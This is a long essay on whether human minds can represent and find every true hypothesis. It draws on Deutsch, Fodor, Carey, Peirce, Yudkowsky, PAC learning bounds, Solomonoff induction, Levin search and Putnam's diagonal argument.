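The physicist David Deutsch makes a bolder claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), that people are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained. He expects the same of any true artificial intelligence. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality are beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper already do. If we lack something that no amount of speed or memory could supply, then the world can't be fully explained, and Deutsch thinks believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

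Being able to compute anything computable is different from being able to explain anything. Turing defined universal computation exactly and proved that a machine could have it, but nobody has done the same for explanation. An ordinary laptop is universal apart from its limited memory, yet it can run a weather model without explaining the storms it simulates. Deutsch treats explaining as a further ability that ordinary computer programs lack. He therefore can't use Turing's proof to show that humans can explain anything, and has to rely on his claim that anything beyond human explanation would be equivalent to the supernatural.

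I don't think that claim works as an answer to Rees, who never said that nothing could explain the aspects of reality in question.

Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but that does not make it supernatural. Deutsch could answer that people are universal explainers and chimpanzees aren't, but that assumes what he set out to show. His point about speed and memory is better, though it depends on how much tools can help.

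### Fodor's puzzle and Perfors's regress

Rule and Piantadosi were arguing against Jerry Fodor, who thought learning could never increase what a mind can express. Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, describes Fodor's puzzle about learning as a circle, because testing a hypothesis about a concept requires already being able to think with that concept. For example, to learn the concept "green or triangular", you would have to test the hypothesis that the things in question are the green or triangular ones.

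In 1975 Fodor argued similarly that nobody can learn a language more powerful than the one they already think in. If a new concept is a combination of old ones, the learner could already express it, and if it isn't, the learner cannot form the hypothesis to be tested. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to programming in Python, where no program you write lets the language express something it could not express before. Fodor later argued that hardly any everyday concepts are combinations of simpler ones, which would make nearly all of them innate, including the concept of fierljeppen, the Dutch sport of pole-vaulting across canals. He admitted at the time that he was not convinced himself.

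Rule and Piantadosi agree with Fodor that learning cannot increase what a mind with unlimited resources could express, but they disagree with him about what the mind starts with. A computer file is not usually a combination of smaller files, but it is a combination of bits. Similarly, there may be no way to define a dachshund using simpler concepts, but if the concept is a computation, some pattern of black and white squares in Rule 110 would express it. The mind could then start with a few operations far simpler than any concept. This answers Fodor's worry that a fixed stock of innate concepts might lack the ones that science needs.

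Perfors reaches a similar conclusion about learning without assuming that people are universal. The argument is that if learning adds new hypotheses to the latent space, some process must add them, and that process determines which hypotheses it could ever add. Those hypotheses and the original ones together form a larger space, which the learner had from the start. If a further process enlarges that space, the same reasoning applies again. The only exceptions would be hypotheses that appeared for no reason at all, and nobody could study that kind of learning scientifically.

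*Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (Amornbunchornvej, 2025) contains a model that illustrates the regress. The learner's concepts are dimensions, and it adds one when its existing dimensions leave too much unexplained. In one example, a learner with one dimension observes (3, 4) and (1, 2). It can express the first number in each pair but not the second, so its total error is 4² + 2² = 20. It adds a second dimension if 20 is more than a fixed penalty for complexity. The second dimension is new to the learner, but the rule only works because the modeller had already supplied the whole plane of possible pairs, and the learner could not add a third dimension however large its error was.

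Perfors's regress applies to every learner, including the indigo bunting. It shows that a learner's latent space is fixed, but that space could still be tiny. Only the argument from universality bears on the size of the human latent space.

Deigan tries to break Fodor's circle by arguing that you can think a thought without already having the ability to think it. Someone who draws a ball at random from a bag of 10,000 might get number 58, but this doesn't show that she had the ability to draw number 58. Many computer models of learning draw hypotheses at random in a similar way. Such a learner could stumble on a hypothesis it had no way of calling up at will, find that the evidence supports it, and be able to use it from then on. This seems right, but the hypothesis was already in the learner's latent space, just as ball 58 was already in the bag. Deigan has explained how a hypothesis could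 become reliably available while the latent space stays the same.

### How children learn to count

Carey thinks children sometimes acquire concepts they previously had no means of expressing. Her best-known example is number. *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* describes three systems with some numerical content that children have before they understand counting. None of these systems can represent exactly ten. Children can keep track of individual objects, but only three or four at once. They can estimate quantities, but too roughly to tell 10 from 11. Their language distinguishes one thing from several, and some languages also mark pairs or threes.

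American middle-class children can recite the number words soon after their second birthday, but at first "one, two, three" means no more to them than "a, b, c". They then learn what "one" means and take the other number words to mean something like "some". Seven to nine months later they learn "two", then "three", then "four". Throughout this period they cannot produce a set of five things on request, or say what number results from adding one thing to a set of five. They come to understand how the list represents number only a year and a half or two years after learning to recite it.

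Carey calls the process behind this "Quinian bootstrapping", after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The child memorises the list as a placeholder, a string of words with almost no meaning, and separately learns to recognise sets of one to four things. Then the child notices that counting a set of three ends on the word "three", and that moving to the next word is like adding one more thing. Finally, the child makes a leap and supposes that this works for the rest of the list, so that "seven" means one more than "six". The list seems to be important, because communities without one, such as the Pirahã of the Amazon, show no sign of any number system beyond the three early ones.

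Piantadosi and colleagues showed in 2012 that a program could learn the number words in the way Fodor had in mind, by combining concepts it already had. The program starts with 15 basic operations and evaluates more than 11,000 hypotheses. It eventually learns a rule that gives "one" for a set with one member. For a larger set, the rule removes a member, finds the number word for the remaining set, and gives the next word in the counting sequence. Before learning this rule, the program passes through stages much like a child's. Carey replies that 11,000 hypotheses is entirely unrealistic for a child, and that there would be far more if the researchers had not limited the program to relevant operations.

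She also cites an experiment on Alex, a grey parrot whom the researcher Irene Pepperberg had trained for decades. Alex could already say how many objects were in a set of one to six, and could name the numerals 1 to 6. Pepperberg taught him names for the numerals 7 and 8, and then that 7 is bigger than 6 and 8 is bigger than 7, without ever pairing the new names with sets of objects. The first time anyone asked him how many things were in a set of seven, he answered correctly. When experimenters asked him for the colour of the set that had seven or eight blocks, he was right 11 times out of 12. Alex was only one bird, but it is hard to believe that he learned what the new names meant by searching through thousands of combinations.

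Carey concedes that whether counting increases what a child can express depends on what logic children are born with, which nobody knows. She says she will withdraw her claim that it does if they start with enough logic to define the numbers. The philosopher Georges Rey argues that a child possesses every concept it could eventually come to use, and so possesses "seven" from birth. Carey calls this notion of possession "unproblematic, but empty", because nobody denies that children have the potential to think whatever they later think. It is empty as an account of how children learn, but the representation claim is about this potential, which includes every concept that a child has ever learned.

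Carey's work matters more for the selection claim. It suggests that a learner may be unable in practice to reach a hypothesis without first building something else, often from words or symbols that other people supply. The same is true of adults. Clatterbuck and Gentry, in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, quote the philosopher Ned Block's memory of his first physics course, where he met "energy", "momentum", "acceleration" and "mass" all at once. He learned how these terms related to one another and how to calculate the right answers with them, but he never learned to define them in words he already knew.

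### Finite memory and chunking

An actual brain is not Turing-universal, because it has limited memory and eventually dies. Parab notes that people have to manage their concepts with limited working memory and speed. A machine with a strict enough limit on time or memory provably cannot carry out some computations that a less restricted one can. Fodor accepted that a larger memory might let a mind express new concepts, but he thought such limits were theoretically uninteresting and chose to argue about minds without them. But these limits matter if the question is what people can actually represent.

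Rule and Piantadosi answer that people get around these limits by chunking, which means naming a combination of symbols and then treating the name as a single symbol. They imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at a time, and so cannot express a concept that takes six. If it names two chunks of three symbols each, it can combine the two names into a two-symbol expression that stands for all six.

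A simple example shows how much this helps. Suppose the mind has only two basic symbols, B and W, and at first can express none of the 64 strings of six such symbols. It then names BBB "X" and WWW "Y". Now it can express BBBWWW as XY, and BWWWBW as BYBW. It can express all 38 strings that contain three Bs or three Ws in a row, but not the other 26. One of those is BWBWBW, which it could have expressed if it had named BWB instead.

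Chunks can also contain other chunks. "Acceleration" means the rate at which velocity changes, and "velocity" means the rate at which position changes. If an expression has five symbols and each stands for five others, it covers 25 basic symbols. With ten such levels, it covers nearly ten million.

Chunking still requires a person to remember what each name stands for. It helps a great deal with a theory that uses the same parts repeatedly, but much less with one that doesn't. A person who read 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would read about seven billion words in eighty years. An exact description of every molecule in a glass of water would surely be longer than that. If the shortest statement of some truth were that long, no person could read it all, let alone hold it in mind, but a computer with enough storage could.

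So finite minds have bounded latent spaces, and a mind with more memory could represent some truths that ours cannot. How much this matters depends on how many important truths are too long for us to represent. The laws of physics that we know are short, but a full account of cancer or of an economy may not be. Even when a truth has a short statement, people may be unable to express it today because they lack the right chunks, but able to once someone has named a few more. This limits what they can propose next, so it supports the selection claim more than the representation claim.

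### Truths that no program matches

A universal machine can only carry out computations, and the world might contain things that no computation matches. Cantor's argument about sentences and real numbers also applies to programs, and it shows that most endless sequences of 0s and 1s can't be generated by any program. If a star flickered on and off forever in such a sequence, every program for predicting it would eventually make a mistake.

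Physicists have not identified any process like this, and it is hard to see how they could be sure they had, because any finite record can be reproduced by a program that lists it. If they recorded a million flickers as digits, a program containing those digits would fit the record, even if every shorter program did badly.

People can also think about things they cannot compute. Mathematicians can define particular uncomputable sequences exactly, in a few lines. Someone could therefore suggest that the star follows one of them, and this would be a good hypothesis even though nobody could work out all its predictions.

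Rule and Piantadosi's other assumption, that the mind is a computation, may be easier to dispute. Someone who agrees with McGinn about bats could accept all of Turing's mathematics and still hold that no program captures what echolocation feels like.

### Carrying out a theory and understanding it

Suppose that a more intelligent species sent us a theory of turbulence as a long list of instructions, with directions for entering measurements of a river and reading off a prediction. Someone could work through it with pencil and paper, compare the predictions with the river's behaviour and become confident that the theory was true. They would have a hypothesis, since the instructions imply that some observations are more likely than others, but it is much less clear that they would understand it.

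This would be an extreme case of psychological closure. Physicists may not find quantum mechanics intuitive, but they know what its parts do. They can often tell roughly how a result will change before they calculate it, and they have used the theory to design lasers and transistors. The person with the instructions could do none of this. If a prediction failed, they would not know which line to change, so they would have little idea what hypothesis to try next.

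Working by hand is also slow. A computer that performs a billion steps a second does more in one second than a person could do in thirty years at one step a second. In practice, people would give the instructions to a machine and read the answers. Deutsch is right that tools can supply speed and memory, but these would not by themselves give people an understanding of the theory. For that, someone would have to find a way to break the theory into parts that people can think with, and Turing's proof does not guarantee that such a way exists.

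### Expressing a truth and finding it

Even a short and intelligible truth may be hard to find. Rule and Piantadosi illustrate this with several word processors that all have a full keyboard and can therefore produce any text, including *The Hobbit*. They estimate that the novel contains 587,000 bits of information, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. A typist with only a keyboard has to supply practically all of that information, about as much as J. R. R. Tolkien had to supply to write the book.

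Another word processor has 19 extra unlabelled buttons, each of which adds one chapter of *The Hobbit* to the page. There are about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ orders in which to press them, so choosing the right one takes 57 bits. The two programs can produce the same texts, but this one needs about ten thousand times less information from the typist to produce *The Hobbit*.

Rule and Piantadosi propose the same kind of measure for how far a mind possesses a concept. They take the total information in the concept and subtract the information the learner has to get from outside. On this measure, a mind that starts with only a few universal operations possesses almost nothing of the concept of a carburetor, because it would have to get nearly all the information from something like a class on car repair. The result can be negative. People are inclined to think of space and time as Newton did, and this may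 be why they need more information to learn relativity than it takes to state it.

If people can represent anything computable, then they can represent the true theory of any computable thing, but only in the sense that a keyboard can be used to type *The Hobbit*. The information needed to pick out that theory must come from what is already in their heads or from what they observe.

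## How much evidence it takes to single out a hypothesis

Charles Sanders Peirce, the philosopher from whom Chomsky took the phrase "admissible hypotheses", was puzzled by how quickly scientists find true theories. In *Guessing*, an essay from around 1907, he estimated that a being with no sense of what is plausible could think of at least a million million explanations for any phenomenon, which is too many to test. Yet Galileo and other great physicists reached true theories after a few wrong guesses, and Peirce did not believe they were merely lucky.

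### Peirce's puzzle

The puzzle was pressing because testing a hypothesis can take so much work. In a 1901 essay on Hume and miracles, Peirce wrote that several able people can spend their whole working lives disproving a single hypothesis. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he added that hypotheses arrive in an "overwhelming flood", and that testing each one takes so much time, energy and money that we should choose which to take up on grounds of economy.

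Most of the million million hypotheses are absurd. *Peircean abduction* (Paavola, 2005) quotes some that Peirce made up in 1901, in which a physicist might attribute a surprising laboratory result to the positions of the planets or to something the dowager empress did five hours earlier. Peirce argued that science could never have made any progress if such ideas were as likely to be true as sensible ones.

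Peirce called the reasoning that leads to a new hypothesis "abduction". Someone observes a surprising fact, notices that it would be no surprise if a certain hypothesis were true, and concludes that the hypothesis is worth suspecting. For example, Mars sometimes seems to move backwards across the sky, as we would expect if Earth and Mars both go round the sun. But abduction doesn't explain how anyone thinks of the hypothesis, which has to be in mind already for the second step. Peirce acknowledged this, and in later life he proposed that people have an instinct for guessing, though as late as 1883 he had denied that abduction needed any such help. A newly hatched chick does not work through every possible theory before it pecks at food, and he thought that human minds, having developed under the laws of nature, also lean towards the truth. He claimed only that the instinct is right far more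 often than chance would allow, though still wrong more often than right.

Evolution may well have made people good at guessing where a stone will land or what a rival intends, but good guesses about light or gravity were less useful to our ancestors. de Waal (2016), in *Charles Sanders Peirce and the Abduction of Einstein*, defends Peirce's account but accepts that the guessing instinct may be less trustworthy so far from everyday experience. Einstein thought that experience could suggest the basic laws of physics but never determine them. He called them free inventions of the human mind and regarded the success of physics as a miracle.

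Part of the answer is probably that physicists don't start from the full million million. Peirce noted that earlier knowledge leaves fewer hypotheses to guess among, and Galileo had a good deal of it. People may also have more evidence than they realize. Peirce wrote that after somebody stole his watch on a steamboat, he lined up about twenty waiters and chatted with each of them. He learned nothing he could put into words, but he made himself pick one and felt certain. A detective followed a different suspect, but a pawnbroker's description later matched Peirce's man. Peirce is the only source for the story, and a blind guess would have been right about one time in twenty. Better evidence comes from experiments he ran with the psychologist Joseph Jastrow, in which one of them pressed on the other's finger and changed the pressure by less than one per cent. Even when the subjects were sure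 they could feel no difference, they guessed the direction of the change correctly more often than chance.

### Bits and selection

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby thought people wrongly admire geniuses for producing ideas, when the hard part is choosing among them. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) wrote that "nothing is easier than the generation of new ideas", since a kaleidoscope or a noisy vacuum tube will produce them endlessly. A child doodling at random could write $\cos^2 x + \sin^2 x = 1$, which is true for every $x$, but would just as readily write that the sum is 2. As the child learns mathematics, they write fewer equations because they stop writing the false ones.

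Ashby measured selection in bits. With eight equally likely suspects, three yes-or-no questions are enough to find the culprit if each answer rules out half of those who remain. In general, singling out one of $N$ equally likely possibilities takes $\log_2 N$ bits. The child's equation has 13 symbols, and if each could have been any of 50, singling out the equation takes about 73 bits. Singling out one of Peirce's million million explanations would take about 40.

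Ashby also gives the example of an employer who needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection. The employer's secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits. Ashby concluded that a machine could likewise select more than its designer had, if the designer specified what would count as an answer and the machine found it. This is right, but the machine still has to get the additional bits from somewhere, as the secretary gets them from the directory.

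A yes-or-no question supplies a full bit only if both answers are equally likely, which is why Ashby's fastest method halves the possibilities each time. Peirce gives much the same advice in *The Uncertainty of Scientific Results*, where he says that scientists should try to make each hypothesis "as near an even bet as possible". When a fridge breaks, for example, it is better to ask whether the fault is electrical than whether it is in one particular wire. If a hypothesis has one chance in a thousand of being true, finding out whether it is true supplies only about a hundredth of a bit on average.

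The number of bits needed to identify a hypothesis doesn't determine how many experiments it takes. Suppose a machine has a thousand dials with a hundred settings each, and only one combination works. Identifying that combination takes about 6,600 bits. If engineers can test each dial separately, they need at most 100,000 trials. If they can only test whether the whole combination works, they could need up to $100^{1000}$ trials, because each failure rules out only one combination.

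### Einstein's confidence

In 1919 Arthur Eddington led expeditions to observe a solar eclipse and test general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the results went against him, he supposedly replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. (One reader points out that nobody has found a contemporary source for the story.) The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defends the reply in *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007).

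His argument depends on how much evidence someone needs before a hypothesis is even worth singling out. A bit of evidence is an observation that doubles the odds of a hypothesis against its rivals, as each yellow jellybean did for bag B. If there are 100 million equally likely hypotheses, evidence in favour of the true one changes its probability like this:

| Bits of evidence | Probability of the true hypothesis |
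|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10 | about 1 in 98,000 |
| 20 | about 1% |
| 27 | about 57% |
| 34 | about 99.4% |

Someone with 20 bits of evidence still has about a hundred candidates that fit it equally well. It takes about 27 bits to make the true hypothesis more likely than not, and only seven more to make it almost certain. Yudkowsky reasons that when Einstein first thought of the equations of general relativity, he must already have had enough evidence to pick them out, or he would not have got them right. Einstein is unlikely to have had exactly that much evidence, so he probably had far more and was entitled to be sure. The same reasoning applies if the idea was a hunch, because the brain needs evidence to produce a correct hunch too.

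The economist Robin Hanson replied that most theorists who think they have the right theory are wrong, so Einstein could just have been lucky. Yudkowsky answered that luck could not explain how often people guess right. People propose many wrong theories for each right one, but nowhere near quintillions. Even if the ratio is ten to one, those who guess right must have had a great deal of evidence.

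The arithmetic supports both of them. If scientists choose among 100 million equally likely theories and are right once in eleven tries, they must already have about 23 bits of evidence. So most of the evidence needed to single out a theory does come before anyone proposes it. But a theory they propose still has only a 9% chance of being true, and raising that to 99% takes about ten more bits. Yudkowsky has a strong argument that proposing a good theory is hard, but a much weaker one that its author should be certain of it. Whether Einstein was an exception depends on how he reached his theory.

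Other readers objected that scientists often take up hypotheses that the evidence only half supports. One gave the example of the physicist George Stokes, who proposed in 1845 that moving objects drag the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, along with them. This explained the failure to detect the ether and fitted what Stokes knew, but in 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau found that moving water does not carry light along at the water's full speed. In a discussion of the essay that MinibearRex (2011) opened, the commenter JoshuaZ accepted that Kepler's and Newton's theories fitted Yudkowsky's account, but said that theories of burning did not. Some chemists thought that a burning object gives off a substance, phlogiston, and others that it takes something from the air. Both ideas explained why a candle goes out in a closed jar. Decades of careful weighing settled the matter by showing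 that some metals get heavier when they burn.

Another commenter, lessdazed, replied that Yudkowsky was describing what an efficient reasoner needs. People use evidence badly, so when they have narrowed a question to a few hypotheses, a cleverer reasoner could probably have settled it with the same observations. That may often be true, but not when the rival hypotheses make the observations equally likely. Both theories of burning predicted that the candle would go out, so watching it could not help even a very clever observer choose between them.

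The objection therefore refutes the idea that a hypothesis worth proposing is usually worth believing. Peirce would have agreed. He wrote that a working scientist "entertains hypotheses which are almost wildly incredible", and thought it mattered more that a hypothesis be easy to refute than likely. A chemist with a hundred candidates can reasonably test one that has a 1% chance of being true. But Yudkowsky is still right that most of the 27 bits are needed just to find a hypothesis worth testing, because even half-supported hypotheses are a very small fraction of the possible ones.

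### How much more evidence a larger space requires

If people can represent a vast number of hypotheses, one might expect them to need a vast amount of evidence. For a finite hypothesis space, computer scientists have a standard bound that shows otherwise. It comes from a theory of learning that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Suppose that a program is learning to tell poisonous mushrooms from safe ones. It looks at labelled examples and accepts any rule that gets all of them right. It has enough examples if

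$$m \geq \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of examples, $|H|$ is the number of rules in the space, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. $\epsilon$ is the highest error rate the learner will accept on new mushrooms, and $\delta$ is the highest chance it will accept of ending up with a rule whose error rate exceeds $\epsilon$.

To prove the bound, we call a rule bad if it mislabels more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of mushrooms. The chance that a bad rule labels one random example correctly is less than $1-\epsilon$, so the chance that it labels all $m$ correctly is less than $(1-\epsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\epsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them labels all $m$ correctly is less than $|H|e^{-\epsilon m}$. Setting $|H|e^{-\epsilon m} \le \delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the bound.

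Suppose the learner accepts an error rate of 5% and a 1% chance of failure. If there are $2^{30}$ rules, about a billion, then 508 examples are enough. If there are $2^{60}$, then 924 are enough. The second space is a billion times larger, but the learner needs less than twice as much data. Each doubling of the space requires only about 14 more examples.

These numbers are much larger than Yudkowsky's 27 bits because each mushroom provides little evidence. A rule that is wrong 5% of the time will usually classify the next mushroom correctly, and when it does, the evidence favors the true rule by only about 0.07 bits.

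The bound assumes that the true rule is in the space and that new mushrooms come from the same woods as the examples. It does not cover how long the program takes to find a rule that fits. It guarantees only that the rule will usually be right, not that it will be true. No number of examples can distinguish two hypotheses that differ only in cases that never come up. For example, a physicist who had only ever measured slow objects could keep Newton's laws of motion forever, because their errors at low speeds are too small to notice.

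### Why a learner needs preferences

The bound works only because even $2^{60}$ rules are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Suppose a mushroom's cap, gills and stem can each take two forms, which makes eight kinds of mushroom. There are $2^8$, or 256, possible rules for labeling the eight kinds as poisonous or safe. A forager who knows the right labels for five kinds can rule out all but eight of these rules. Each of the other three kinds is poisonous under four of the remaining rules and safe under the other four. If the forager began by treating all 256 rules as equally likely, an unfamiliar kind still has a 50% chance of being poisonous, even if all five familiar kinds were poisonous.

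This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert, who argued that some truths are beyond human imagination, proved the best-known version for learning in 1996. It states that every learning method does equally well on cases it has not seen, averaged over all possible rules. A learner therefore can't use data to predict those cases unless it already favors some hypotheses over others.

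With 30 features instead of three, there are about a billion kinds of mushroom. For a learner that considers only $2^{30}$ rules, 508 examples are still enough. If it considers every possible rule, the bound rises to about 15 billion examples, which is more than the number of kinds of mushroom.

One way to avoid this is to restrict the hypotheses, as Chomsky does, but a learner can also keep every rule, rank them by prior probability, and accept the first one that fits all the examples. The same proof then works with $1/P(h)$ in place of $|H|$, where $P(h)$ is the prior of the true rule. If that prior is 1 in $2^{30}$, 508 examples are enough, even if infinitely many less likely rules come after the true one. An unbounded latent space therefore need not slow learning down, as long as the true hypothesis comes fairly early in the order.

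The theorem doesn't determine which order is right. Many scientists prefer simple hypotheses, but how simple a hypothesis seems depends on the concepts used to express it, and the preference helps only if the world is simple in those terms. Peirce's idea of a guessing instinct can be read as the claim that people start with a good order. In that case, many of the 40 bits his puzzle seems to require come from evolution and earlier discoveries, and the scientist needs to find only the rest.

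### When the truth is not on the list

All these calculations assume that the true hypothesis is somewhere on the learner's list. Statisticians call the situation misspecification when it isn't. Suppose that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 50% of the time and that it does so 90% of the time. The learner flips it 100 times and gets 70 heads. The likelihood of that sequence under the fair coin, divided by its likelihood under the biased one, is

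$$\frac{0.5^{100}}{0.9^{70} \times 0.1^{30}} \approx 1{,}260$$

If the two hypotheses were equally likely to begin with, the learner is now more than 99.9% sure that the coin is fair. More data strengthen this false belief. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the odds in favour of the fair coin are about $10^{31}$ to 1. The learner has applied Bayes' rule correctly and still become almost certain of something false, because the fair coin fits the data badly but the only alternative fits even worse.

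The learner can discover the problem by checking whether the favoured hypothesis predicts what happened. A fair coin flipped 100 times should land heads about 50 times, with a standard deviation of 5. Seventy heads is four standard deviations above that, and a fair coin would produce 70 or more in only about one of every 25,000 sets of 100 flips. The other hypothesis predicts 90 heads with a standard deviation of 3, so it fits the result even less well. Since neither hypothesis fits, the learner should suspect that some other hypothesis is true.

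The check depends on what the learner decides to count. Every exact sequence of 100 flips is equally unlikely if the coin is fair, so that probability can't show whether the coin is fair. Counting heads can reveal a biased coin, but not one that strictly alternates between heads and tails, because that coin would give exactly 50 heads. To detect the alternation, the learner would have to count how often the result changed from one flip to the next, which would be about ten standard deviations above the average for a fair coin. To choose a useful check, a learner needs at least a vague idea of how the hypotheses on the list might be wrong.

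A false hypothesis can also fit all the evidence for a while. Three yellow jellybeans in a row are what we would expect from bag B, even if they came from the third bag, and only a green bean would rule out bag B.

Even a clear failure shows only that the true hypothesis is missing from the explicit space. It may still be in the latent space, and may be as easy to think of as the hypothesis that a coin lands heads 70% of the time.

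To prepare for this, the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that some probability be reserved for a "catch-all", the hypothesis that none of the others is true. Suppose the learner gives 45% to each of the two original hypotheses and 10% to the catch-all. To update on the 70 heads, the learner must know how likely they would be if the catch-all were true. One option is to treat every possible bias, from 0% to 100% heads, as equally likely. The catch-all then rises from 10% to about 99%, and the learner no longer believes the coin is fair.

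That works because "some other bias" is a fairly definite idea. We can't do the same calculation for a catch-all that covers everything nobody has thought of. For example, nobody can say how likely an eclipse observation would be if the true theory of gravity were one that no physicist had imagined. The philosopher Wesley Salmon therefore recommended comparing only the theories that scientists have. This avoids the impossible calculation, but it can show only which known theory is doing best, as in the case of the fair coin.

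A more modest use of the reserve is to make room for new hypotheses. When someone thinks of one, its probability comes out of the reserve, so the odds among the old hypotheses don't change. Suppose the learner thinks of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and moves 5 of the 10 percentage points to it. The 70 heads are about 3,700 times as likely under this hypothesis as under the fair coin, so it now leads the fair coin by about 400 to 1. The learner must not count the evidence twice. If it chose 70% because it had seen 70 heads, it must give the hypothesis the prior it would have deserved before the first flip, when 65% or 80% might have seemed just as plausible.

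Nobody has a formula for the size of the reserve, but a learner whose theories keep failing should hold back more than one whose theories keep succeeding. The reserve can also cover hypotheses that the learner cannot represent, since even a mind with a bounded latent space can think "something else is true." But such a mind could never move that part of the reserve to the correct hypothesis.

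## What computing theory proves about finding a hypothesis

A learner may have enough evidence to identify the true hypothesis and still not have found it. By the sample-size bound, choosing among $2^{60}$ mushroom rules takes less than twice as many examples as choosing among $2^{30}$. But a computer that tests a million rules a second needs about 18 minutes to test $2^{30}$ rules and about 36,500 years to test $2^{60}$.

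Each additional bit doubles the work, which limits how much faster hardware can help. A computer a million times faster could test $2^{60}$ rules in under two weeks, but would need more than 38,000 years for $2^{80}$. To do much better, a learner needs a method that avoids testing most of the hypotheses. Computer scientists have proved several theorems about how good such a method can be. Some apply to every learner that works by computation, which may include people.

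### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that considers every computable hypothesis. It sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, which could encode any series of observations, and predicts each digit before it appears. Its hypotheses are all the programs that print such sequences. A program $L$ bits long gets a prior probability of $2^{-L}$, and the learner immediately drops any program that prints a wrong digit.

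Suppose the digits so far are 010101 and only two programs match them. One is 10 bits long and alternates forever. The other is 15 bits long and prints 010101 followed by endless 1s. The odds that the next digit is 0 are then $2^{-10}$ to $2^{-15}$, or 32 to 1. In reality infinitely many programs would match, and the learner would add up all their weights.

This learner makes few bad mistakes. Let $M(x)$ be the total prior of the programs whose output begins with the digits $x$. The learner's probability that the next digit is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$. If an $L$-bit program generates the true sequence, its output always matches the digits seen so far, so $M(x)$ never falls below $2^{-L}$. But whenever the learner gives the correct next digit a probability of one half or less, $M$ falls by at least half. Since $M$ starts at no more than 1, this can happen at most $L$ times. If a 1,000-bit program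 generates the sequence, the learner will make at most 1,000 such mistakes, however long the sequence is. *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) describes Solomonoff's more general result that, even when the sequence involves chance, the learner's probabilities rapidly approach the true ones, provided that a computer could calculate the true ones.

No computer can run this learner. Calculating $M$ requires determining which programs will print more digits and which will run forever without printing another, and Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. A computer can estimate $M$ by running more programs for longer, and the estimate will rise towards the true value. But a prediction is one such estimate divided by another, so it can rise or fall as the computer runs more programs. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff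 induction* that nobody can even be sure the latest approximation is better than the one before.

Some researchers nevertheless treat Solomonoff's learner as an ideal that real programs can approach, for instance by putting a time limit on each hypothesis. Sterkenburg is sceptical, with good reason, because every computable approximation loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive. The priors also depend on the programming language, since a sequence that a 10-bit program can produce in one language might need a 10,000-bit program in another. Any prediction method that a computer can run would count as an approximation under some choice of language and time limit, so the advice to approximate the ideal doesn't rule out any of these methods.

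Neth points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that two common defences of the ideal conflict. One is that the choice of language doesn't matter because learners that use different languages will agree in the long run. The other is that we can approximate the ideal even though it is incomputable. But the approximations need not agree with each other, even in the long run.

### Levin search

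In the early 1970s Leonid Levin, a young mathematician in Moscow, found a related method that a computer can run. It works on problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. The computer runs every possible program in parallel, gives each $L$-bit program a fraction $2^{-L}$ of its time, and checks whatever the programs print until something passes. If an $L$-bit program can solve the problem in $t$ steps, and checking the solution takes $c$ steps, Levin search needs at most about

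$$2^L\,(t + c)$$

steps. The factor $2^L$ is the price of not knowing which program to use. It stays the same however large the problem is, so Levin search is never more than a constant factor slower than the best program for the job, apart from the time spent on checking. This is true even if nobody has ever thought of that program.

The constant is enormous, however. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, notes that Levin search may be extremely slow even on problems that a program of about 10 bytes, the length of a ten-letter word, solves quickly. Ten bytes is 80 bits, so Levin search could take about $2^{80}$, or $1.2 \times 10^{24}$, times as long as the short program. If that program took one second, the search could take nearly three million times the age of the universe.

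Trevisan also proves that no universal search can greatly reduce this slowdown unless every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. For any such problem that has a solution, a program that just prints the solution is hardly longer than the solution itself. If a universal search slowed down only in proportion to, say, the square or cube of the length of the program it had to find, it would soon find this program and so solve the problem.

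Computer scientists call this the question of whether P equals NP. P is the set of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the set whose solutions it can check quickly, where "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). In November 2026 a company publicly set AI agents to work on the question, and within about twenty hours they had 457 computer-checked lemmas but no answer. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report talk of unpublished breakthroughs, but nobody has published a solution.

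Experts have also been wrong about which problems are hard. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov thought no method of multiplying large numbers could be much faster than the one taught in schools. For two 1,000-digit numbers, that method takes a million single-digit multiplications. Anatoly Karatsuba then found a method that needs only about 60,000.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Solomonoff's learner can detect every computable pattern, but no computer can run it. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no method of prediction can both detect every computable pattern and be computable itself. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to turn inductive reasoning into a set of formal rules. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof, which shows how to build a sequence that defeats any computable method:

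1. Ask the method how likely it is that the first digit will be 1.
2. Write down whichever digit it considers less likely, or 0 if it considers them equally likely.
3. Show it the digits so far, ask about the next one, and again write down the less likely digit.
4. Continue forever.

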